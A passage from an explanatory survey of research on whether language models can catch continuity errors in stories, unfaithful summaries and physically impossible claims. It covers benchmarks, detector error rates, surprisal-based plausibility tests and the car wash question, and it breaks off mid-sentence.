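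Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether models could find plot holes. They count a statement as a continuity error if the rest of the story, together with what readers know about the world, implies that it is false. To create an error, they took an old story by a human author and picked a fact from its first act. A GPT-4 model rewrote the story as if that fact were false, and they joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. At least three people judged each result, and the researchers kept those that a majority accepted as real errors. The test had 207 flawed stories and 207 untouched ones, averaging 731 words. A second set of 200 stories averaged 2,703 words.

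| Checker | Accuracy on short stories | Accuracy on longer stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 54% |
| o1, medium reasoning | 70% | 61% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason | 64% | 56% |
| English undergraduates | 76% | not tested |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

On the short stories, the best model matched the nine undergraduates, who read a sample of 50. On the longer stories, which were at most 4,000 words long, most models did little better than guessing. On a stricter score that also required the checker to identify the conflicting sentences, o1 got 53% on the longer stories, while a checker that always answered "no error" would have got 51%.

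Longer reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not o3-mini, whose stricter score on the short stories fell from 52% to 47% when its reasoning grew from under 1,000 tokens to over 5,000. Sclar and colleagues note that reasoning models often stuck to a false suspicion. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Many of the mistakes were false alarms. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged a contradiction when a character said he would not try on any suit more than once and then tried on several suits. Models also treated bluffing as inconsistency and magic as a breach of logic. The undergraduates rarely made mistakes of that kind, but they overlooked more details. A simpler program, which compared every sentence with every other, was the worst at locating errors. It raised many false alarms, as would be expected from comparing 780 pairs of sentences,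 and these brought its stricter score on the short stories down to 4%.

Sclar and colleagues then used their best checker, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a second pass to vet its findings, on stories that models had written. It flagged 14% of the human originals and between 27% and 53% of the modern retellings, depending on which model wrote them. The originals served as the sound stories in the main test, so most of the flags on them are probably false alarms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the retellings were less consistent. The checker also flagged summaries more often than their originals. In one summary, Claude 3.5 Haiku left out that a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, so the dragon chases the prince while supposedly still asleep.

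There is less evidence for factual documents. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) tested models on sets of documents like those a search tool might fetch. The models found conflicts between two documents most easily and usually had the most trouble with a document that contradicted itself, where accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%.

### How often long stories contradict themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, wrote 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and gave them to a range of models. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not one of the writers, searched each story for suspicious passages, compared them in pairs and quoted both sides of every contradiction. The main measure is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

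density = errors / (words / 10,000).

| Writer | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 0.09 |

GPT-5 made about one error in every eleven stories. GPT-4o made equally few errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. Some errors in the collection are glaring. In one story set in Victorian London, Lady Emily takes out an iPhone and later posts on Instagram.

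The real rates could be higher, since o4-mini missed many errors in a separate test. A Qwen model wrote 200 stories with 1,000 planted inconsistencies, and o4-mini found 550 of them. Two professional web novelists found only 171, but they earned a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so a careful human editor would probably find more.

False alarms, on the other hand, could inflate the rates. The checker's precision in that test was 88.4%, which implies about 72 flags that matched no planted error, or 0.36 per story. That is roughly equal to the error rate reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the 72 may have been real errors by the Qwen model, so the true false-alarm rate is unclear. The ranking of the writers is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

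Mistakes about factual details, such as names, numbers and appearances, were the most common, followed by mistakes about time and plot. Contradictory dates or times were separated by an average of 29.7% of the story's length, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. For inconsistencies in narrative perspective, the average was only 4.7%. A model that reread only its last few paragraphs would therefore miss most of the contradictory dates and times.

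Li and colleagues found that errors grew roughly in line with a story's length. If every pair of statements were equally likely to clash, a story twice as long would have about four times as many errors. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long, though it cautions that this doesn't mean longer stories are easier to write. The number of pairs is therefore a better guide to how much work it takes to check a text than to how many contradictions the text contains.

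A model's uncertainty as it writes might help locate contradictions. Li and colleagues measured this uncertainty as next-token entropy in two Qwen models, and found that it averaged 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole. They suggest that a system could stop and check its text whenever entropy rises above a threshold, but they did not test this. The signal may not be very specific, because contradictions often involve names, dates and numbers, which are harder to predict than ordinary words even when the model gets them right.

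## Errors in summaries of a source text

A model that summarises a document has the facts in front of it. To find a mistake, it only has to compare the summary with the document, and it needn't remember anything about the people involved. But the comparison lets some absurd statements through, because the document itself may be absurd. Suppose the source is this invented obituary:

> Elsa Marlow, born in York in 1931, was ambassador to Peru from 1958 to 1963. Her mother lived to 190.

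A checker can test whether the source supports each statement in a summary and whether the statement could be true at all.

| Statement in the summary | Does the source support it? | Could it be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Marlow was ambassador to Peru for about five years. | Yes | Yes |
| Marlow's mother lived to 190. | Yes | No |
| Marlow was born in Leeds. | No | Yes |
| Marlow, born in 1931, became ambassador to Peru in 1858. | No | No |

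Comparing the summary with the source would flag the last two statements but not the mother's age. A checker that uses only general knowledge of the world would flag the mother's age and the 1858 embassy, but not the statement about Leeds.

Researchers call a summary faithful if it sticks to its source, even when the source is wrong. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) contrast faithfulness with factuality, which means agreement with the real world. Possibility is a weaker requirement than factuality, since a claim that someone was born in Leeds can be possible but false.

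Tests of summaries generally reward faithfulness to the source, even when the source is impossible. Vectara, a software company that ranks models by how well they summarise, instructs them: "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." If a source gave a woman's age as 190, a summary that changed it to 90 without comment would break that rule. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) also counts it as an error if a summary of a conversation uses world knowledge to correct a speaker. A high score on these tests therefore shows that a model can compare two texts, but is little evidence that the model would notice an impossible age.

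A summary can be both faithful to its source and true if it attributes the source's impossible claims, as in "The obituary gives her mother's age as 190." Ramnath and colleagues call it *viewpoint distortion* when a summary instead presents a speaker's claim as fact. They found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between people and an AI assistant. They consider it harmless when little is at stake but a problem in, for example, a bank's records of customer calls.

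### Comparing one sentence with another

In the simplest version of the task, the source is a single sentence. Gogoulou and colleagues gave models a sentence and two paraphrases or translations of it, one of which contained something the original did not support. The model had to pick out the unsupported one. If the original is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and windy" is unsupported, but "it is cold" is acceptable because it only leaves something out.

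The best language model on English paraphrases, a Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.86 over six wordings of the prompt. A much smaller program, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.90. On Swedish paraphrases, the small program scored 0.92 and the best language model 0.83. On translations, the larger language models beat the small program in three of four directions.

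The wording of the prompt strongly affected some models' scores. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.35 when asked which English paraphrase was a "hallucination", with no definition of the word, and 0.87 when asked which one supported the source. Some low scores therefore reflect trouble interpreting the question rather than an inability to compare two sentences.

The task is also easier than real checking in one respect. Exactly one of the two sentences was always bad, so a model never had to decide whether there was an error. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

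### Checking whole summaries

Tests on whole summaries do include sound ones, and many report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the share of sound summaries that the checker passes:

balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false-alarm rate) / 2.

Guessing gives 50%, and so does flagging everything.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers on four collections of human-labelled summaries. GPT-4o did best, with an average balanced accuracy of 77.4%. On the hardest collection, the top score was only 68.8%, from o3-mini, but that collection was built from articles chosen because existing checkers disagreed on them.

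Tamber and colleagues raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0% by showing it examples of errors. The hard collection has ten summaries of each of 75 articles, so before asking about one summary, they could show the model the other nine, with the errors that people had marked in them. o3-mini then flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that contained a definite error (81%) and 27 of the 203 sound ones (13%). The examples are outside help, though, because they may point to details that the tenth summary also gets wrong.

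Another 84 summaries added information that was not in the article but that the annotators knew to be correct. For example, if the obituary had mentioned only Peru, a summary might have added that Lima is its capital. The checker flagged 34 of these summaries, or 40%. Those flags are false alarms only if the user accepts true information from outside the article.

The human labels can also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked two older collections of news summaries and agreed with the original labels 86% to 89% of the time. Two people then reviewed 141 cases in which at least one model disagreed with the label. When both models disagreed with it, the reviewers sided with the models in about 71% of cases in one collection and 87% in the other.

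Some apparent false alarms are therefore errors that the first annotators missed, but the second review probably favoured the models. Both reviewers were co-authors of the paper, read the models' explanations before deciding, and never re-examined cases in which the label and both models agreed. They also initially disagreed with each other on 12% of the disputed cases in one collection and 17% in the other. The original agreement rates are less impressive than they look, because only 18.4% of summaries in the larger collection had errors, so a checker that approved every summary would have agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

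A model checking a summary has more text to search when the source is longer. *LongNovel* (2026) tests models on 600 summaries of long passages from Chinese novels and English books. Half of the summaries contain errors. Models made some of these errors while writing summaries, and the researchers had models insert the rest deliberately. The table gives balanced accuracy by approximate source length in tokens.

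| Checker | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |

The paper's conclusion that performance falls as the source gets longer holds for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the older models tested, but not for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The two sets with the longest sources have only 100 summaries each, which gives a margin of error of seven to nine points either way, so the difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 could be due to chance.

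Many of the mistakes were again false alarms. Models flagged sentences that only reworded the source or left out a minor detail, and sometimes proposed a "correction" identical to the original sentence. In other cases, a model described an error and then concluded there wasn't one. The human annotators agreed closely on which summaries had errors (a score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but unlike the models, they saw each faulty summary next to a sound version.

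### Which errors models catch

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of error. Ramnath and colleagues asked models about one kind at a time, again using the summaries of conversations with an AI assistant. These are balanced accuracies for whole summaries.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the wrong order | An answer comes before its question | 78.4% | 73.4% |
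| Claim presented as fact | "The assistant looked up a recipe", when it only said so | 78.0% | 56.8% |
| Added explanation | The user was probably hungry | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| Wrong speaker | The user's praise goes to the assistant | 70.8% | 72.9% |
| Details wrongly linked | Roasted beets and potato salad become roasted potato and beet salad | 68.8% | 54.1% |
| Added conversation | The user asks for a side dish nobody mentioned | 62.8% | 64.7% |
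| Changed meaning | A mushroom recipe becomes a tofu recipe | 55.0% | 51.6% |

Both models were fairly good at noticing when a summary had swapped the speakers, but hardly better than guessing at noticing a changed meaning. Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the models tolerate small changes that the annotators, who were fairly strict, did not. That could explain why a model missed an exaggeration, but it is a less convincing explanation for missing the tofu error. The changed-meaning category includes both kinds of error, so we can't tell from its average whether the models missed the obvious changes or only the subtle ones.

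Other attempts to rank error types have given different results. Gogoulou and colleagues sorted their errors into eleven types, including wrong names, numbers, dates and genders, and found no clear pattern in which ones the models missed. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) found that models did relatively well on wrong digits, units and periods. It also separated errors that the surrounding text reveals from errors that require world knowledge to detect, and tentatively concluded that current models can detect a large part of the first group. People wrote the text in that study, and the models had no source to compare it with, so the result bears more on ordinary proofreading than on summaries.

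None of these studies directly compares glaring errors with subtle ones. When researchers plant errors in summaries, they usually substitute details that leave the sentence plausible. One pair of sentences in *InFi-Check* (2026) differs only in whether a woman's last stage role was in *My Fair Lady* or *Bless This House*. Both are possible, so a reader needs the source to tell which is correct.

Impossible errors should be easier to catch than other errors if the model also checks whether each statement makes sense, because it can then catch an error even when it misses the conflict with the source. For example, dating the embassy of a woman born in 1931 to 1858 both contradicts the source and is impossible. But these tests prompt the model only to check for conflicts with the source.

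### Automatic scores and current error rates

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so most published error rates depend on a program. The oldest programs count the words a summary shares with its source, which means they can score an impossible sentence higher than a correct one. If the source reads "Marlow became ambassador to Peru in 1958" and the summary changes the year to 1858, six of the summary's seven words still match, or 86%. A correct summary that reads "She took up the Lima embassy in 1958" shares only two of its eight words with the source, or 25%.

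Newer measures compare meanings or have a language model judge the text. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested several kinds of measure on dialogue and question answering, and found that most matched human labels inconsistently and agreed weakly with one another. GPT-4 was the most reliable, with an average weighted F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. Weighted F1 averages the scores for faulty and sound answers according to how common each is. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of conversations and 0.49 on another.

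In the study by Kulkarni and colleagues, two of the measures seemed to agree with the better ones on some of the data, but only because they classed every answer as a hallucination and most of the answers were hallucinations. That study did not test summaries, but *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found a related problem with models that judged summaries of hotel descriptions and reviews. Some models systematically marked too many errors, and others too few.

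These weaknesses affect the best-known ranking of models by their summaries. In late 2025 Vectara relaunched its leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own detector, which the company also sells, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model that had just been released, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

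How much of that is real error depends on the detector. If a share p of the summaries contain errors, and the detector has hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the rate it reports is

reported rate = h × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose that only 5% of a model's summaries contain errors, and that a hypothetical detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The reported error rate would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.135, or 13.5%, and most of the flagged summaries would be sound. An earlier open version of Vectara's detector averaged a balanced accuracy of 65.8% on whole summaries in tests by Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara. The company now uses a commercial version, which may well be more accurate.

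Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores models separately on staying grounded in a supplied document and on questions they must answer from memory.

| Model | Grounded in the document | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro knew considerably more than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less faithful to the document, by more than the margin of error. One possible reason is that a model with more knowledge has more to add that isn't in the document. A newer model's better general knowledge therefore does not guarantee better summaries. Companies have since replaced all these models, so current rates may differ.

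### False summaries of the news

Millions of people could see such errors in Apple's AI summaries of iPhone notifications. In December 2024 the BBC complained that a summary of its notifications contained the false claim that the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare had shot himself. In January 2025 another summary named the darts player Luke Littler as world champion before the final had begun, when the news was that he had won his semi-final. Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps later that month.

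A careful comparison with the original notifications should have caught both errors, but checking only whether the claims were possible would not have, since a prisoner can shoot himself and a darts player can win a championship. The unsupported statement about Littler became true that evening, when he won the final.

AI assistants answering questions about the news usually combine several sources. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. Sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, were the most common, at 31%, and checking whether a claim is possible wouldn't detect them.

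In one case, ChatGPT still named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. The first Elsa Marlow biography contains the same kind of error, since she died in 1961 but was ambassador until 1963. But the biography gave both dates, while an answer that gives only the pope's name contains nothing impossible. A model whose training data ended before April 2025 would even confirm the answer from memory. Checking it against a source would reveal the mistake only if the source was recent enough to report his death.

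## Telling the impossible from the improbable

A model with no source to check a biography against can reject a mother aged 190 only if it has learned roughly how long people live. Researchers have tested for this kind of world knowledge by measuring the probability a model assigns to a sentence or by asking the model whether the sentence is plausible. The two methods can lead to quite different conclusions about what models have learned, and most of the pessimistic findings come from measuring probability.

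### The probability of a sentence

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its words, one after another:

P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

Researchers often convert a word's probability, P, to surprisal, which is −log P and is higher for less expected words. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In a typical test, the model processes two nearly identical sentences, one possible and one impossible, and passes if it gives the possible one the higher probability. A model that guessed at random would pass half the time.

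*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used 1,215 such pairs. The final version covers five models released between 2018 and 2023, all long out of date. Many of the pairs only swapped two nouns, so both sentences contained the same words. The models almost always scored "The teacher bought the laptop" higher than "The laptop bought the teacher." When both events could happen, as with "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny," they scored the likelier one higher less consistently, though still more often than chance. Replacing a sentence's words with synonyms changed its score more than rewriting it in the passive, which made little difference.

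A teacher buying a laptop is both possible and ordinary, so a model could prefer that sentence for either reason. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated the two, and also varied whether the key word was related to the rest of the sentence. These are their endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …":

| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the sentence? |
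|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

They tested 35 models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, that had learned to predict text but had no further training in following instructions. The models were good at preferring typical events to impossible ones. The hardest pairs set a possible event with an unrelated word against an impossible event with a related one:

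- The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer.
- The car was given a parking ticket by the brake.

An explorer is unlikely to write a parking ticket, but it is impossible for a brake to write one. However, "brake" often appears near "car", which raises its probability. On pairs of this kind, no model tested did better than chance, and many did worse, in both English and Mandarin. Making the models bigger didn't help. Michaelov and colleagues also tracked a family of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, during training. None rose above chance on these pairs, and the larger ones tended to get worse as training went on.

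The researchers chose these pairs so that relying on related words would give the wrong answer, which makes the result a worst case. The sets were small, with 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin ones, and the impossible sentences all had the same fault, an object doing something only a living thing can do. Still, impossible claims in a biography usually consist of related words. "She was ambassador to Peru until 1963" fits a diplomat's biography, even if the diplomat died in 1961.

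### Four categories of event

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) used more varied impossibilities in *Shades of Zero*. They wrote 70 descriptions of everyday actions, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. Impossible events break a law of nature but can happen in a story, while inconceivable ones make no literal sense even in a story. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the descriptions into the four categories, with "nonsense" as the label for inconceivable events. In another, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100.

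| Category | Example | People who chose the intended category | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Baking a cake inside an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | Baking a cake inside an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | Baking a cake inside a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | Baking a cake inside a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

People separated impossible events from inconceivable ones fairly well, even though they rated both as almost equally unlikely. They disagreed on the boundary between improbable and impossible, which matters most to a checker, calling 7% of the improbable events impossible and 12% of the impossible ones improbable.

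Hu and colleagues then measured the surprisal of each ending in five models, from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. In every model, average surprisal rose with each category from probable to inconceivable. A simpler program that only counted how often word sequences occurred in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories, so the models had learned more than which words appear together.

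This result is consistent with the parking-ticket failures. Hu and colleagues mainly compared averages and, unlike Michaelov and colleagues, did not choose words to mislead the models. An average difference can be too small to outweigh the effect of a closely related word in a particular sentence.

The difference between improbable and impossible also seems hard to learn. Hu and colleagues examined one model at ten points in its training and found that it separated improbable from impossible events later than it separated probable from improbable events or impossible from inconceivable ones. Young children have similar trouble and often judge that merely unusual events can't happen.

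### Why a probable sentence can be false

The probability of a sentence measures how likely someone is to write it, not how likely the event it describes is. Hu and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. People write about unusual events more than ordinary ones, so unusual events are overrepresented in text. People also write fiction, where "dragon" is very likely to follow "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", although dragons don't exist. And people use metaphors, which can be common in print but impossible if taken literally.

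A true statement can also have a low probability because there are many alternatives. Suppose a model has written "Elsa Marlow married in" and assigns equal probability to twenty years, including 1949. Each year gets 5%, even the correct one. The 5% reflects uncertainty about the date and doesn't indicate whether a marriage in 1949 is possible.

Liu, Oh and Demberg (2026), in *Unpredictable But Expected*, found the same problem with events that are odd but appropriate. One of their stories introduces Mary as a surprising person, then has her dig a hole with either a shovel or a fork. Experiments on reading speed suggest that people then process "fork" more easily than "shovel". In nine Llama and Qwen models, the introduction raised the probability of "fork", but "shovel" remained more likely on average.

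Even when the context favors an unusual word, any particular unusual word will almost always get a low probability, because many alternatives share the total. Suppose a model puts 80% of its probability on 40 equally likely unusual tools, including "fork," and the remaining 20% on "shovel." Each unusual tool gets 2%, so "shovel" is ten times as likely as "fork." A checker that flagged low-probability words would flag "fork."

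Sentence probability can also fail to reflect plausibility when the grammar allows more than one reading. In the English phrase "the nurse of the patient who had a fever", for example, either person could have had the fever, but the patient is more likely. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Turkish sentences with this kind of ambiguity. When world knowledge favoured one reading, native speakers chose it 38.9 percentage points more often. In three language models, the effect on probability was weaker and inconsistent, and in one of them it was reversed.

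### Information that the probabilities hide

A model can represent the difference between possible and impossible events internally without giving the possible ones a higher probability. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for this difference in the numbers that models compute as they process a sentence. They took pairs such as a cake baked in an oven and a cake baked in a freezer, and recorded the numbers at the final full stop of each sentence. They then subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences over all the pairs:

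v = average of (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the lists of numbers for the two sentences. The result, v, is a direction that runs from impossible to probable. To compare two new sentences, they multiplied each sentence's numbers by the matching numbers in v and added up the products. The sentence with the higher total should be the more possible one.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new pairs as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better. They also did better on pairs designed to mislead, some of which came from the same collection as the parking-ticket sentences. In one such pair, a microscope funds scientific research in one sentence and a traveller funds it in the other.

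The researchers also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. These are three of their results for Gemma 2 9B, next to predictions based on sentence probability:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for …" | People who said it was possible | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
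| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

As with the claim about Elsa's mother, only the size of a number makes these sentences possible or impossible. Sentence probability barely distinguished five hours awake from five years awake. The internal directions ranked them correctly, but rated five years awake as more possible than people did. Lepori and colleagues needed labelled examples to find the directions, so their results show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses the information when it writes. They have only preliminary evidence that changing the model's internal values along these directions changes what it writes.

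### Asking the model

Asking a model directly about a claim lets it reason before it answers. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5 and two Qwen models to reason about how expected each event was and rate it from 0 to 100. When the story described Mary as surprising, the ratings were higher for the fork than for the shovel, in line with human reading times.

The models needed an obvious hint, however. They did poorly when only the structure of the sentence suggested that something unusual was coming, as in "What she was digging the hole with was a fork." Even when Mary was describing a dream, where almost anything can happen, 57% of the summaries of the models' reasoning contained the conclusion that the unusual event didn't fit.

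*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and eight psycholinguistics students judged the plausibility of 120 sentences. The sentences came in sets of four that differed only in who performed the action. In one set, the person catching a soccer ball with their hands on a soccer field was a goalie (clearly plausible), a referee (somewhat plausible), a hockey player (somewhat implausible) or a ballerina (clearly implausible).

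The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another, with an average kappa of 0.530 compared with 0.529. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if two raters agree on 65% of sentences and chance alone would produce 25%, kappa is 0.40/0.75, or 0.53. Of the six models tested as judges, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the researchers' standard for replacing a human rater. Sentences near the boundary were the hardest, and the best model correctly rated only 57% of the "somewhat implausible" ones. The students also disagreed most about those sentences.

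Explicit judgement by recent models is therefore a much better test than sentence probability, although neither study included many truly impossible events. A ballerina can catch a ball, for example. Judging whether she or a hockey player is more likely to do so is harder than rejecting a claim that someone is 190 years old, so these models very probably have the knowledge to reject that age when asked about it. This doesn't show whether they use that knowledge while writing a biography.

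### Nonsense with a context

The model's answer also depends on the question. "Could this make sense?" is too easy to answer with yes, as Olsen and Padó (2026) show in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*. They took 200 implausible, impossible or meaningless sentences from five collections by other researchers. Two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, described a situation in which each sentence would make sense. People rated the sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense), first alone and then with the description.

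The average rating rose from 3.87 to 5.33 with Phi's contexts and from 3.85 to 5.38 with Llama's. Both annotators gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest score when they saw it alone. It scored 6 with Llama's context, in which flashes of lightning make the objects in a portrait seem to run. One context for "A human is evacuated from a bottle" was a science fiction story. Both models failed on a few sentences, including "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall."

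Even without a context, people spread their ratings almost evenly over the scale, so many of these supposedly nonsensical sentences made some sense to them. The models rated the sentences without a context lower, and Llama's most common score was 1. This difference may come partly from the procedure, because the human raters kept switching between sentences with and without a context, which could have encouraged them to imagine contexts of their own. Only two people rated each sentence in each context, and their scores agreed only weakly.

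So the question given to a checker has to specify the kind of text. Elsa's mother can live to 190 in a fantasy novel or a story about tortoises. In a biography, the useful question is whether the claim could be literally true of a human being. But a checker that takes every word literally will flag contradictions that aren't there. "She died on stage in Leeds in 1961 and gave up comedy the following year" is consistent, because "died" here means that her act got no laughs.

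### A president's grandson

A claim can also look impossible and be true. John Tyler, the tenth president of the United States, was born in 1790, during George Washington's presidency, according to the Reagan Library's *"White House Kids" Series* (2023). His grandson Harrison Ruffin Tyler died on 25 May 2025 at 96, Newsday (2025) reported. NPR's *Harrison Ruffin Tyler, grandson of the 10th U.S. president, dies at 96* (2025) reports that the president was 63 when his son Lyon was born in 1853, and that Lyon was 75 when Harrison was born in 1928.

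A checker that assumes no man has a child after the age of 60 would allow a grandfather to be at most 120 years older than his grandchild. It would reject the true statement that President Tyler was 138 years older than his grandson Harrison. Raising the age limit to 80 would allow a gap of up to 160 years, so the checker would accept the Tylers. But if a model gave Elsa Marlow, born in 1931, a grandfather born in 1790, the checker would accept him too, even though the most likely explanation would be that the model had skipped a generation or two.

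The dates in the two claims are almost the same, so no age limit can accept the true one and reject the false one. A rule strict enough to catch every mistake of this kind would also reject the true claim about the Tylers. The mother's age is easier to check because nobody has come close to 190, so a limit can be set well above the longest documented lifespan and still catch the error.

The accuracy of a strict rule depends on how often real exceptions turn up. If a large collection of biographies contains 980 grandfathers wrongly listed as more than 130 years older than their grandchildren, and 20 who really were, a rule that flags them all will be right 98% of the time. But people like to write about remarkable families, and the Tylers' dates are one reason Harrison drew so much press attention. If the collection contained 500 real cases and the same 980 errors, the rule would be right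 only 66% of the time (980 out of 1,480). The rule will therefore tend to perform worse on texts about people known for something unusual.

### Common sense as agreement

Most people would probably doubt the Tyler dates without an explanation, and Harrison Tyler himself acknowledged that they were hard to believe. This doubt matters if common sense is whatever a community agrees on, as Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) hold in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*. They argue that most tests of common sense instead treat the test designer's opinion as the right answer, although other people may not share it.

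The data cover 4,407 statements. Each of 2,046 participants judged 50 of them, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Participants disagreed even about familiar sayings. Of the 21 people who judged "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed with it.

Each person or model gets two scores. Consensus is how often its opinion matches the majority's, and awareness is how often it correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The overall score is

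commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness).

Someone who agreed with the majority on 80% of statements and predicted it on 90% would score √(0.80 × 0.90), or 85%.

Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants, while Claude 3 Opus scored higher than only about a third. Most of these models are now old. The statements also included many opinions and proverbs, which have little to do with impossible biographies. Almost all the models scored better when the researchers counted only statements of fact or statements about the physical world. People also agreed more about facts than about opinions.

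Human opinion is a sensible guide to which errors an ordinary reader would find glaring, but a poor guide to what is true. In the data used by Lepori and colleagues, 47% of people said that nobody could stay awake for five days, although an American teenager, Randy Gardner, stayed awake for 11 days in the winter of 1963–64. A checker that matched human opinion perfectly would be just as unsure about a biography that mentioned this. It should look the claim up, as with Karl Witte's doctorate at 13.

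## Having the relevant knowledge and failing to use it

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. It also cites a later test of 53 models, in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

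These models could certainly have explained what a car wash is for, but they answered as if they didn't know. Similarly, a model writing a biography could give someone a lifespan of 190 years, even though it would reject that figure if asked about it.

In experiments on this failure, the absurd premise nearly always comes from the user. Training rewards models for doing what users ask, which encourages them to go along with a user's premise but not with a claim of their own. The experiments therefore show that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it, but not how often this happens with claims the model makes up. They apply most directly to text the model writes from a user's contradictory material, such as a biography of Elsa Marlow based on notes in which she dies in 1961 and leaves her embassy in 1963.

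### A rule that only shifts the odds

Li and colleagues examined the car wash question in seven open models by changing the distance, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. At each distance they computed

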